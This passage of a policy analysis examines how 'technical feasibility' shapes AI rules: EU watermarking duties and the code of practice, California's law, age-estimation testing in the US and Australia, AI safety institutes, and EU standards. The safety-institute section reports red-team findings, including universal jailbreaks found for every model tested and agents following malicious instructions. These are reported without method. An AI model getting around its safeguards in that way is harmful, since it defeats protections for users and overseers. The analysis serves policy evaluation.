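Newer compression software uses AI to rebuild the sound instead of storing a reduced copy. This can disrupt watermarks that withstand ordinary processing, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). Engineers can train a watermark to survive one such program, but *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that this does not reliably protect it against others.

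Video has similar problems. *RobustSora* (2025) cites a benchmark in which attackers could both remove and forge the marks of four existing methods. A forged mark may do more damage than a missing one, because it can make a genuine recording look fake.

### The feasibility clause in Article 50(2)

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a few months before Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature*. The Act's preamble gives watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods as examples, with no preference among them. Article 50(2) requires companies' marking and detection methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In judging feasibility, companies may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

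In March 2026, five months before the duty began, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues complained in *Transparency as Architecture* that it was unclear who determines feasibility, by what standard and when. They also found no working definition of the four qualities. The European Commission defined them in July in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The table lists these definitions and the measures available for each quality.

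| Quality | The Commission's meaning | Available measure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the detector to tell the system's output from other content | No number; an assessment with users |
| Reliable | The detector is accurate under normal conditions | Error rates for different lengths and types of content |
| Robust | The detector stays accurate after common edits and deliberate attacks | The same error rates after a chosen set of edits and attacks |
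| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems | No agreed standard yet, except for signed records |

The legal terms don't match the technical ones. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that "robustness" was the only one of the Act's terms that researchers used in the same sense. Gowal and colleagues call a watermark "effective" if the detector finds most marks with few false alarms, which the Commission would call "reliable". A regulator who looks up a watermark's "effectiveness" in a laboratory paper may therefore find a measure of its reliability instead.

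The Commission defines a technically feasible method as one that companies can implement with currently available technology. This standard is objective, so a small company can't argue that a method is infeasible because its own engineers are unable to implement it. The Act does let authorities consider cost separately. Companies must also improve their marks as the state of the art advances.

This settles much about the standard and timing, but less about who decides. Each company makes the first judgement, and national authorities can challenge it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

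The guidelines also exclude source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions. These are among the hardest things to watermark, but the Commission says it excluded them because they have little to do with protecting people from deception. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered by the duty, so their poor results on code are less relevant to the law than they suggest.

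### How the code of practice used the research

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on June 10, gives more detailed instructions. According to the Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply, while others have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

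The code follows the research closely in several places. Because no single method has all four qualities, companies must normally use two, a signed record and a watermark. The code requires only one for plain text, on the grounds that it "cannot transport metadata". This is one of the clearer cases in which feasibility decided the content of an AI rule. The official reason is technical, and the exception covers exactly the content that has the problem. A general wish to spare companies expense would not explain why the same companies' pictures and recordings normally need two marks. The code also accepts a single mark for AI built into physical products that keep their output in a closed environment, but justifies that exception by proportionality.

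Companies must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, even though the mark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text, according to the code. The detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed 61% of marked passages of that length. The drafters dealt with this by letting companies restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, who are less likely to mistake a weak signal for proof. Anthropic makes its text detector available only to selected organisations, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

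The code requires more robustness than laboratories can deliver. The "typical processing operations" that marks must withstand include paraphrasing and repeated translation, as well as cropping and compression. Text watermarks generally do not survive paraphrasing or repeated translation. The requirement is tolerable only because it applies "to the extent technically feasible", which may mean that a text's watermark does not have to survive translation at all.

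The code also sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "low error rates" and lets companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could therefore report success after quite different tests. Companies have until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together, so for now someone who finds a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector.

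The European Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its list shows that 95 signed the part on marking and detection. Most of the others signed only the part on visible labels.

### The grace period

Shortly before the duty began, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Generative systems already on the market before August 2 got until December 2, 2026, to comply, and companies do not have to go back and mark older content, according to the law firm COBALT (2026). New systems had to comply at once. The distinction makes engineering sense because a company can build a watermark into a new system but has to retrofit an old one. But companies worried about customers or costs would have welcomed the delay just as much.

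Anthropic has added text watermarks to its older models, which suggests that retrofitting is possible. In six of those models, however, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The grace period ended three days ago, so there is no useful evidence yet of how many companies met the deadline.

### California's AI Transparency Act

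California passed a narrower law in 2024. Services with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, and let users add a visible label. The law does not cover text. The EU's duty has no such threshold and concerns machine-readable marks, while the dispute in India was over the size of a visible label.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires the visible label to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Gowal and colleagues cite research showing that AI has made visible watermarks ineffective. Read literally, the Act requires a label nobody can build, but its feasibility exception may excuse companies from most of that requirement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a separate clause requires the hidden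 disclosure to name the provider, among other things, "to the extent technically feasible and reasonable". The word "reasonable" lets a company object on grounds of cost as well as engineering.

California's duties were to start on January 1, 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved the date to August 2. The National Law Review explains that the state wanted to match the EU's timetable, which is not a technical reason, though the delay did give companies seven more months to develop their tools. Leaving out text is consistent with the research, since text is the hardest of the four media to mark, but that alone doesn't show why legislators excluded it.

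### Laboratory averages and individual items

Researchers usually report how a watermark performs on average over thousands of items, but people who use a detector want to know whether a particular item is marked. Suppose a journalist checks a 200-token statement with a detector that finds 39% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If half of the statements the journalist receives carry the watermark, a positive result makes it about 97% likely that this one does, and a negative result still leaves a 38% chance that it does. If only one statement in 100 carries the watermark, most positive results are wrong.

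Other common measures have the same limitation. Research papers on video, such as *SKeDA* (2026), often report bit accuracy, the share of a hidden message's bits that the detector reads correctly. Suppose a message has 16 bits and the detector has an independent 95% chance of reading each one correctly. Bit accuracy would average 95%, but the detector would read the whole message correctly only 44% of the time, unless the designers add error correction.

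An average also assumes a typical mix of edits, but a person who wants to deceive others will look for the edit that defeats the watermark, which for AudioSeal is cutting the start. AudioSeal's average over the two cuts would be about 0.55, which doesn't reflect its result for either one.

### What the clause leaves undecided

The EU could pass a duty to mark AI-generated content before the research was settled because the duty applies only as far as marking is "technically feasible". The duty has changed what companies do. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it, while Anthropic says it introduced its own to comply with the AI Act. Without the feasibility clause, legislators would have had to exclude text, as California did, or demand reliability that no company could achieve. The duty can also become stricter as methods improve, as in South Korea.

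The clause does not set an acceptable error rate. Under the same text, one national authority might accept a detector that misses 61% of short passages because nothing better is available, while another might object that a stronger setting exists, even though it alters the model's choice of words a little more. The clause may also discourage companies from developing better watermarks, since doing so raises the standard they have to meet.

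*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) proposes that companies stop claiming general robustness and instead obtain a certificate before release, issue signed detection reports and recalibrate the detector afterwards. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to disclose their settings, release matching outputs with and without the watermark, and accept independent audits under a common test protocol. Either approach would give regulators numbers to debate, and the most useful would be the share of watermarks missed at a fixed rate of false alarms, reported separately for each length, language and kind of edit.

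The code requires signatories to give national authorities access to their marking and detection systems on a reasoned request. An authority with a few capable engineers could use that access to repeat the laboratory tests on deployed systems.

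## Tests run by governments

Governments can also test a technology themselves instead of relying on companies or academics. They have done this most thoroughly for software that checks people's ages. Age checks became an issue for AI law with the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional closeness) for anyone under 18. The bill's sponsor, Senator Hawley (2026), announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026.

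The original bill in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would have frozen every existing chatbot account until its user proved their age. Companies could have checked a government identity document or used another commercially reasonable method that could "reliably and accurately" identify adults and keep minors away from AI companions, but they could not have relied on users typing in a birth date. The bill set no maximum error rate for a reliable method.

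The committee then replaced the bill's entire text. According to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, the new version accepts more methods, such as financial records or an age-verified app store account, but they still depend on a person's identity. EFF objects that millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank. Software that estimates age from a face requires neither. If accurate enough, it could have satisfied the original bill, but it may not satisfy the new one.

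### How well software judges age from a face

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, first published tests of age-estimation software in 2014 and now runs them continuously. Developers take part voluntarily and free of charge, and can submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST. NIST runs the software on about 11 million photographs from government files, taken at US borders, in immigration offices, after arrests and for visa applications in Mexico. The files record people's ages, so NIST can calculate how far off each estimate is.

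The August 2025 update to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms that estimate age from photographs. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the mean absolute error (the average gap between estimated and true age, in either direction) ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. The type of photograph also made a large difference. One algorithm's error was 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs.

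A legislator who wants to keep minors out needs a different figure, the share of minors whom the software estimates to be old enough. Many shops use a rule called Challenge 25, under which anyone who appears younger than 25 has to prove they are over 18. The best algorithm classified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst classified 52% that way, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

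Most algorithms made this mistake more often with girls than with boys, and the error rate also varied by region of birth. One algorithm with a fairly low overall error rate classified 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or older, compared with 3% of boys born there and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. A law that limits only the average error rate would allow such differences.

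A higher required age keeps out more minors but inconveniences more adults. With one of the best algorithms, from the French company Idemia, a required age of 22 let through 1.5% of minors aged 13 to 17 (a weighted average that counted older teenagers more) and sent 8.5% of adults to a second check. A required age of 31 let through almost no minors but sent 25% of adults to a second check.

NIST sets no pass mark, because different uses require different levels of accuracy. It also does not test disguises, make-up or other attempts to fool the software. A legislature can therefore learn from its report how often an algorithm errs on an ordinary photograph, but not whether a 15-year-old who tries to fool it will succeed.

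The results also go out of date quickly. In May 2024 the mean errors for 13- to 16-year-olds ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. That October a new algorithm from the British company Yoti achieved a weighted average error of 1.88 years, as Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported. By May 2026 errors and differences between groups were still falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Unlike a one-off trial, NIST's test can account for these changes because it stays open and NIST reissues the report.

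### How much error to accept

A simple model shows why nobody can call age estimation feasible or infeasible without choosing an error rate. Suppose the estimates are right on average and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance that a person of age *a* passes when the software requires an estimated age of *T* is

Φ((*a* − *T*) / 3),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 15-year-old and a limit of 16, this is Φ(−1/3), or about 37%. The table shows what happens if the law's limit stays at 16 but the platform requires a higher estimate to be safe.

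| Estimated age required | 15-year-olds who wrongly pass | 17-year-olds wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37% | 37% |
| 17 | 25% | 50% |
| 19 | 9% | 75% |
| 21 | 2% | 91% |

The rule is feasible if the legislature accepts that 9% of 15-year-olds will get in and that three-quarters of 17-year-olds will need another way to prove their age. Keeping both errors to 9% would require the standard deviation of the age estimates to fall to about nine months. Halving it to 18 months would not be enough, because a platform that required an estimated age of 17 would let in 9% of 15-year-olds but refuse half of 17-year-olds.

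A second check, such as an identity document, makes wrongful refusals less serious, but it brings back the problem face estimation was supposed to avoid. Many 17-year-olds have no suitable document, and others do not want to show one to a social media company.

### Australia's trial

Australia passed a law in 2024 that bars under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The government paid for a trial of the available age checks, run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British body that certifies such products. A certifier has some interest in laws that create demand for the products it certifies. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some checked documents, some estimated age from faces, voices or hand movements, and others inferred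 it from existing information about the user.

For face estimation, the testers used school students and "mystery shoppers" whose true ages they knew, and ran more than 27,000 image tests. The results for a limit of 16 come from Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025):

| True age | Under 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who passed | 25% | 38% | 59% | 73% | 86% | 91% | 98% |

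The software passed 73% of 15-year-olds, about twice the share that the simple model predicts. The model assumes that the software guesses too high as often as too low, but in this test its guesses were mostly too high. More than half of the 14-year-olds passed, so the typical estimate for them was at least a year above their real age. The high guesses also explain why the software refused relatively few 16- and 17-year-olds. These results cover only the six better products. The testers left out two others because, they wrote, the "consistent poor performance" of those products would have skewed the figures unfairly.

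The trial also found lower accuracy for older adults, for people who were not white, and for women and girls close to an age limit. Developers had too few photographs of Indigenous Australians to train on. The report says vendors have begun to deal with these problems.

The testers called it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to expect the software to enforce an exact age. They advised platforms to set a buffer, accepting people who look clearly old enough and sending those near the limit to a second check. For a limit of 16, they suggested requiring an estimated age of at least 19. They said the software consistently recognised more than 95% of people as over 16 only from a true age of 19, although their own table shows 94% for 19-year-olds. Even if the figure were right, it would not support the advice. Parliament needed to know how many 15-year-olds the software would estimate to be 19 or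 older, and that cannot be worked out from how often it recognises 19-year-olds as over 16.

The main report, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), was much more confident than these tables. It concluded that age checks could be done "privately, efficiently and effectively" and that no substantial technological limitations stood in the way of policy goals. The government summarised the findings as "practical and achievable". This is defensible for the range of methods as a whole, since a platform can combine a face scan with a document check. But these headline conclusions give little indication that most 15-year-olds had passed as 16.

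### The critics of the trial

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, sat on the trial's advisory board until he resigned in August 2025. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* says Pane was concerned about the preliminary findings published in June. The group had accused the project of making claims favourable to the technology, some of which the evidence contradicted.

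Biometric Update's *AATT advisory board member critiques age assurance trial with hyperbole* replied that Pane was complaining about missing evidence before the final report was out. It also argued that the trial needed to find only one deployable product to give a preliminary yes. The Stanford group's definition of technical feasibility is much stricter, requiring a consensus solution. A single product might still satisfy a legislature if every platform could buy it and it made few enough mistakes.

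The Free Speech Union of Australia complained that the trial had no evidence on disabled people and had not followed national standards for research ethics. It also claimed that the trial recommended a system that would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. The combined results instead show 45% of 10-year-olds passing an age limit of 13, and 25% of all under-13s passing a limit of 16. The group may have been referring to a single product, or may have confused the two limits. The correct figures are still bad enough to support its point about accuracy.

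### After the age limit took effect

Parliament had already passed Australia's age limit, so the trial could not have determined whether the country adopted it. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F*, the trial made no policy recommendations and left policymakers to decide whether age restrictions should apply. But the trial helped the government defend its decision to go ahead on December 10, 2025, as planned. The law also doesn't require perfect accuracy, since platforms only have to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts.

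Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The removals made the law seem effective at first, but one child can have several accounts, so eSafety also surveyed families. In the first results of a two-year study, it reported that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% by March 2026. About four in five of the children who would have been expected to have an account still had one.

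The regulator's compliance report, eSafety (2026), found that many children had kept their accounts, opened new ones or passed the age checks. It announced investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed, according to JURIST's *Australia online regulator reports non-compliance with social media ban* (2026). SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches* reported that users could scan their faces an unlimited number of times. One platform had allowed an average of 24 attempts a day but has since ended the practice, according to FBC News.

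Repeated attempts can defeat even a cautious age limit. In the simple model, a 15-year-old has a 9% chance of passing when the platform requires an estimate of 19. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in 24 would be about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, because some people consistently look older or younger than they are. But Hanaoka and colleagues showed that estimates also vary a lot for the same person. They ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, most taken on consecutive days, and the estimate typically changed by one to three years from one picture to the next.

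A platform can easily fix this by limiting attempts, so the problem was in the configuration and is little evidence against the technology. However, the trial's error rates are for single tests, so they don't show how the checks perform when a child keeps trying. A better trial would have paid teenagers to get past the complete system, including the sign-up page and the option to try again.

The survey results also do not prove that platforms broke the law. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator has to show that a platform did not take reasonable steps, and that finding children who still have accounts is not enough. Platforms in Australia could therefore comply with the duty, at least in part, well before the law achieved most of what its supporters wanted.

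### Two AI safety institutes

A face-scanning product that estimates age has a single task, so anyone with photographs and birth dates can measure its accuracy. Frontier models are harder to test because they have thousands of possible uses, and because their most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, are difficult to examine safely. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test these models. Britain and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023.

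The British government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, doing research and sharing information. In the same paper, the government said the institute would not be a regulator. The US institute was part of NIST, which writes guidance and does measurement work but does not regulate AI companies either.

The British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million of initial funding, while Congress provided about $10 million for the American institute in 2024. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and was advertising research posts that paid up to about £145,000 a year. US federal pay rules hold most salaries below roughly $200,000, which was about the same amount at the time. Leading AI companies pay much more than either institute.

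Both governments later changed their institute's mission. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it was also told to assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last duty may make it awkward for staff to report that a strict foreign rule is feasible.

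Neither institute began with the legal power to demand access to a model, so both relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the British institute has similar arrangements. A company that objects to a test can delay access, limit it or end the agreement. But the institutes can test downloadable models without anyone's permission. CAISI ran models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own computers and published its evaluation in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American models tested.

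The institutes publish research papers, summaries of selected tests and, in the British case, free software for running evaluations. They withhold some results, partly for good reason, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would be useful to someone who wants to build one. But a legislator who sees only the summary cannot judge how hard the testers tried, or what the model would have done for someone with more time.

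### Danger and feasibility

Most of these tests check whether a danger exists. If a model gives a novice correct instructions for growing a virus, the result may justify a rule requiring developers to prevent this, but it does not show whether they can. Tests of safeguards come closer to showing that. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in most cases the American testers got around the built-in safeguards they examined.

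The British institute has also measured how much effort such attacks take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The testers found one for every system they examined. But a jailbreak for questions about biological misuse took about 10 minutes to find for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

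A legislator could use this result directly. No developer tested could have met a duty to make safeguards unbreakable, but at least one could have met a duty to make them withstand a skilled attacker for several hours. A law that sets a number of hours would need to describe the attackers and be updated regularly, because attackers improve, and a new version of the model or a change to its filters can make the old result irrelevant within weeks.

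No legislature or agency is known to have changed an AI rule because of an institute's test, though institute staff may have advised on drafts in private. Britain has not passed a general law on frontier models, so its institute has had none to inform. California's SB 53 drew on advice from an expert panel that ran no tests.

Legislators could ask for more useful tests. An institute could take a clause from a bill, build or borrow a system meant to satisfy it, and invite attackers to try to make it fail. It could do this for the chip-location checks that nobody has yet tested against smugglers, or for an order to shut a model down. The institutes already have many of the necessary skills, but somebody has to request the tests before the vote.

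### The US framework of 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order moved the government from occasional agreements towards routine access to AI models. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Events in the same month made it harder to believe that the arrangement was voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its most advanced models for 19 days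 is unlikely to refuse a request for early access.

This partly solves the problem of access but makes secrecy worse. The government can use export controls without first publishing a safety standard or showing that a model failed a test. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Congress therefore can't easily learn whether 30 days is long enough to test a model properly, which dangers the testers look for, or what a developer must do to satisfy them. If officials have found a safeguard that works well enough to require by law, legislators may never hear of it.

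The framework also rests on an executive order, which the next president can revoke, as Trump revoked Biden's. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would give CAISI a statutory role. That would make it harder for a commerce secretary to rename the centre or redirect its work, and easier for Congress to ask it for evidence. But a statutory role would not by itself give CAISI the staff to test every major model in a month, or require it to publish its findings. Congress could use the Act to require CAISI to publish error rates and test methods, with a secret annex for details that would help an attacker.

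## Technical standards and the postponed EU rules

A legislature can use a test result like Australia's only if someone decides how low the error rate has to be. The EU's AI Act leaves many such decisions to committees that write technical standards. The Act sets broad duties on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for such software.

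Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by having legislators set the essential requirements and committees of engineers, companies and other interested parties work out the details. The EU can therefore pass a law before anyone has agreed how to comply with it, and the committees find out afterwards whether they can agree.

### How a standard gets its legal force

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

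1. The Commission requests standards for particular articles of the Act.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 write drafts. Commission officials attend and advise, but do not draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry on each draft, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote.
4. Once the national bodies approve the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission compares the standard with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

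The citation gives a harmonised standard its legal effect, the "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. A company can also comply without the standard, but it must show that its own methods are good enough.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. It uses a checklist to assess whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. A standard that only repeats the Act's broad wording can't pass.

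### Data sets free of errors

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, required the data for training and testing high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, was among those who objected that real data sets could not meet this standard.

The objection was correct. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans and its doctors label each one with 99.9% accuracy. About ten labels will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 22,000. Some errors are also impossible to identify with certainty, because two good doctors can read the same scan differently. Completeness is no easier to achieve, because a developer could always add another patient or another fact about each patient.

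*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out the final wording of Article 10(3) in full. Data sets must still be relevant, but they need only be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Companies must keep them complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had added "to the best extent possible" to its version in December 2022. It said it had changed the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, to make them more technically feasible and less burdensome. The European Parliament wanted companies to vet their data appropriately for errors, which also did not require the data to be perfect.

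Feasibility was the deciding factor in this change. The Council gave it as a reason, and the new wording removes exactly the part of the duty that nobody could meet. The Council also wanted to reduce the burden on companies, but even a company with unlimited money could not have met a demand for perfect data.

### What the draft standard covers

The new wording is feasible but vague, because companies can always check further for errors and it doesn't specify how much checking is enough. JTC 21 is writing a standard, prEN 18284, that should specify this. According to DIN, the German standards body, the standard defines metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct.

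Davenport, who chairs the responsible working group, published an outline of the standard in June 2025. It covers data sets from planning and collection through labelling and release to retirement. It has sections on reducing bias, on deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data, and on keeping test data independent of training data. The outline doesn't give the requirements, and the drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the standard sets any maximum error rate.

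Such a limit would be possible. A standard could, for example, require a company to recheck a random sample of labels. If the company finds no errors in a sample of *n* labels, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 labels.

But if a minority makes up 1% of the people in the data, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them, and three correct labels are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% for that group. The committee would have to decide whether the limit applies to the whole data set or to each group, and which groups count. Statisticians can calculate the sample size each choice requires, but they have no special authority to decide how much protection a minority should get. *Standardised bias* points out that Article 10 sets out principles on bias and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, so a committee could settle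 a question like this as if it were purely technical.

Davenport was open about what the group did not know. The outline of a companion standard on bias includes a request for help with measuring it. The group had also decided not to write rules for Article 10(5), which lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Davenport explained that this was a permission, not a requirement, and that the committee lacked specific knowledge and earlier work to build on, particularly on how to standardise "strictly necessary". Legislators are better placed to settle that, and their 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

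### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in 2023, before legislators had agreed on the AI Act, so their committees began work on requirements that could still change. It issued a revised request in 2025. The original deadline of April 2025 later moved to August 2026, according to the slides in the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025). Most high-risk duties were due to start that month, so companies would have had almost no time to adopt the standards even if the committees had met the new deadline.

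Disagreement over content caused some of the delay. The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that the committees had struggled to agree on the scope of the standards (*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*). In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

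Using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for how organisations manage AI systems, might have saved time because the AI Act requires a similar quality management system. The Commission rejected the standard for this purpose because its definition of "risk" and the aim of its management system differ fundamentally from those in the Act.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, they would skip the final vote on a draft that did well enough in the public enquiry and leave any comments for the next edition. The following month, the Commission was still pressing them for "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

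The quality management draft then failed its enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national bodies voted in favour, and that those that did represented too small a share of the population. The draft drew 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss disputed replies. The final vote took place after all and closed in June 2026, according to the standards catalogue iTeh.

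This draft covers a company's internal procedures and needs no new technology. Its delay therefore shows that the national bodies struggled to agree on a text, and is little evidence that companies could not carry out the duty. The bias standard is better evidence of a technical gap, because its working group was still asking how to measure bias.

### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominated the process. It counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%.

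The Commission replied with a survey from spring 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of 195 eligible people answered it, and ETUC cautions that the respondents may not be representative. If just over half of the respondents came from outside industry and all the non-respondents worked in it, the non-industry share of all 195 would be 38%. The two counts may also classify people differently, since a freelance consultant with corporate clients could count as independent in one and as industry in the other.

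The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Even the Commission says it has no official figures on this.

Head counts are also an imperfect measure of influence, because the national bodies cast the votes. ETUC (2026) complained that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members, and that its right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". It added that only professional standardisers can afford to take part. The EU gives ETUC about €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects, while a large company can pay several engineers to attend AI meetings full-time.

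Companies need to take part in writing the standards, as the Commission argued. They employ many of the people who know whether a test works, and they will have to use the standards. Large technology companies also don't run the whole process. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, and Davenport works at the University of Bath. Secrecy is the greater problem. When an expert calls a test impractical, readers who don't know the expert's employer can't judge whether that is a technical finding or a commercial preference.

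Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Anjinho closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the ombudsman's office announced that Anjinho had still asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

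### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or on a final date if they were not.

The Council and Parliament both rejected this link and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

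| | AI Act as passed in 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | Six months after confirmation, or December 2, 2027, if earlier | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, or August 2, 2028, if earlier | August 2, 2028 |
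| Does the start depend on standards? | No | Yes, until the final date | No |

The final text fixes the start dates at the latest ones the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Under that proposal, the duties for recruitment software would have begun in September 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on March 2 of that year that the tools were ready. Under the final text, they begin in December 2027, even if the standards arrive early.

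With fixed dates, companies can plan ahead, and members of a standards committee can't delay the duties by prolonging an argument. But the duties will start even if the standards are still missing, which is the problem the amendments were supposed to solve.

### Missing standards or industry pressure

There are strong reasons to take the official explanation seriously. CEN and CENELEC had missed their first deadline seven months before the Commission proposed a delay, so the Commission did not invent the problem to justify the proposal. The law firm Cooley describes legal uncertainty about how companies could demonstrate compliance without standards. The original proposal also closely fitted the explanation, because it would have ended the delay early if the standards had arrived.

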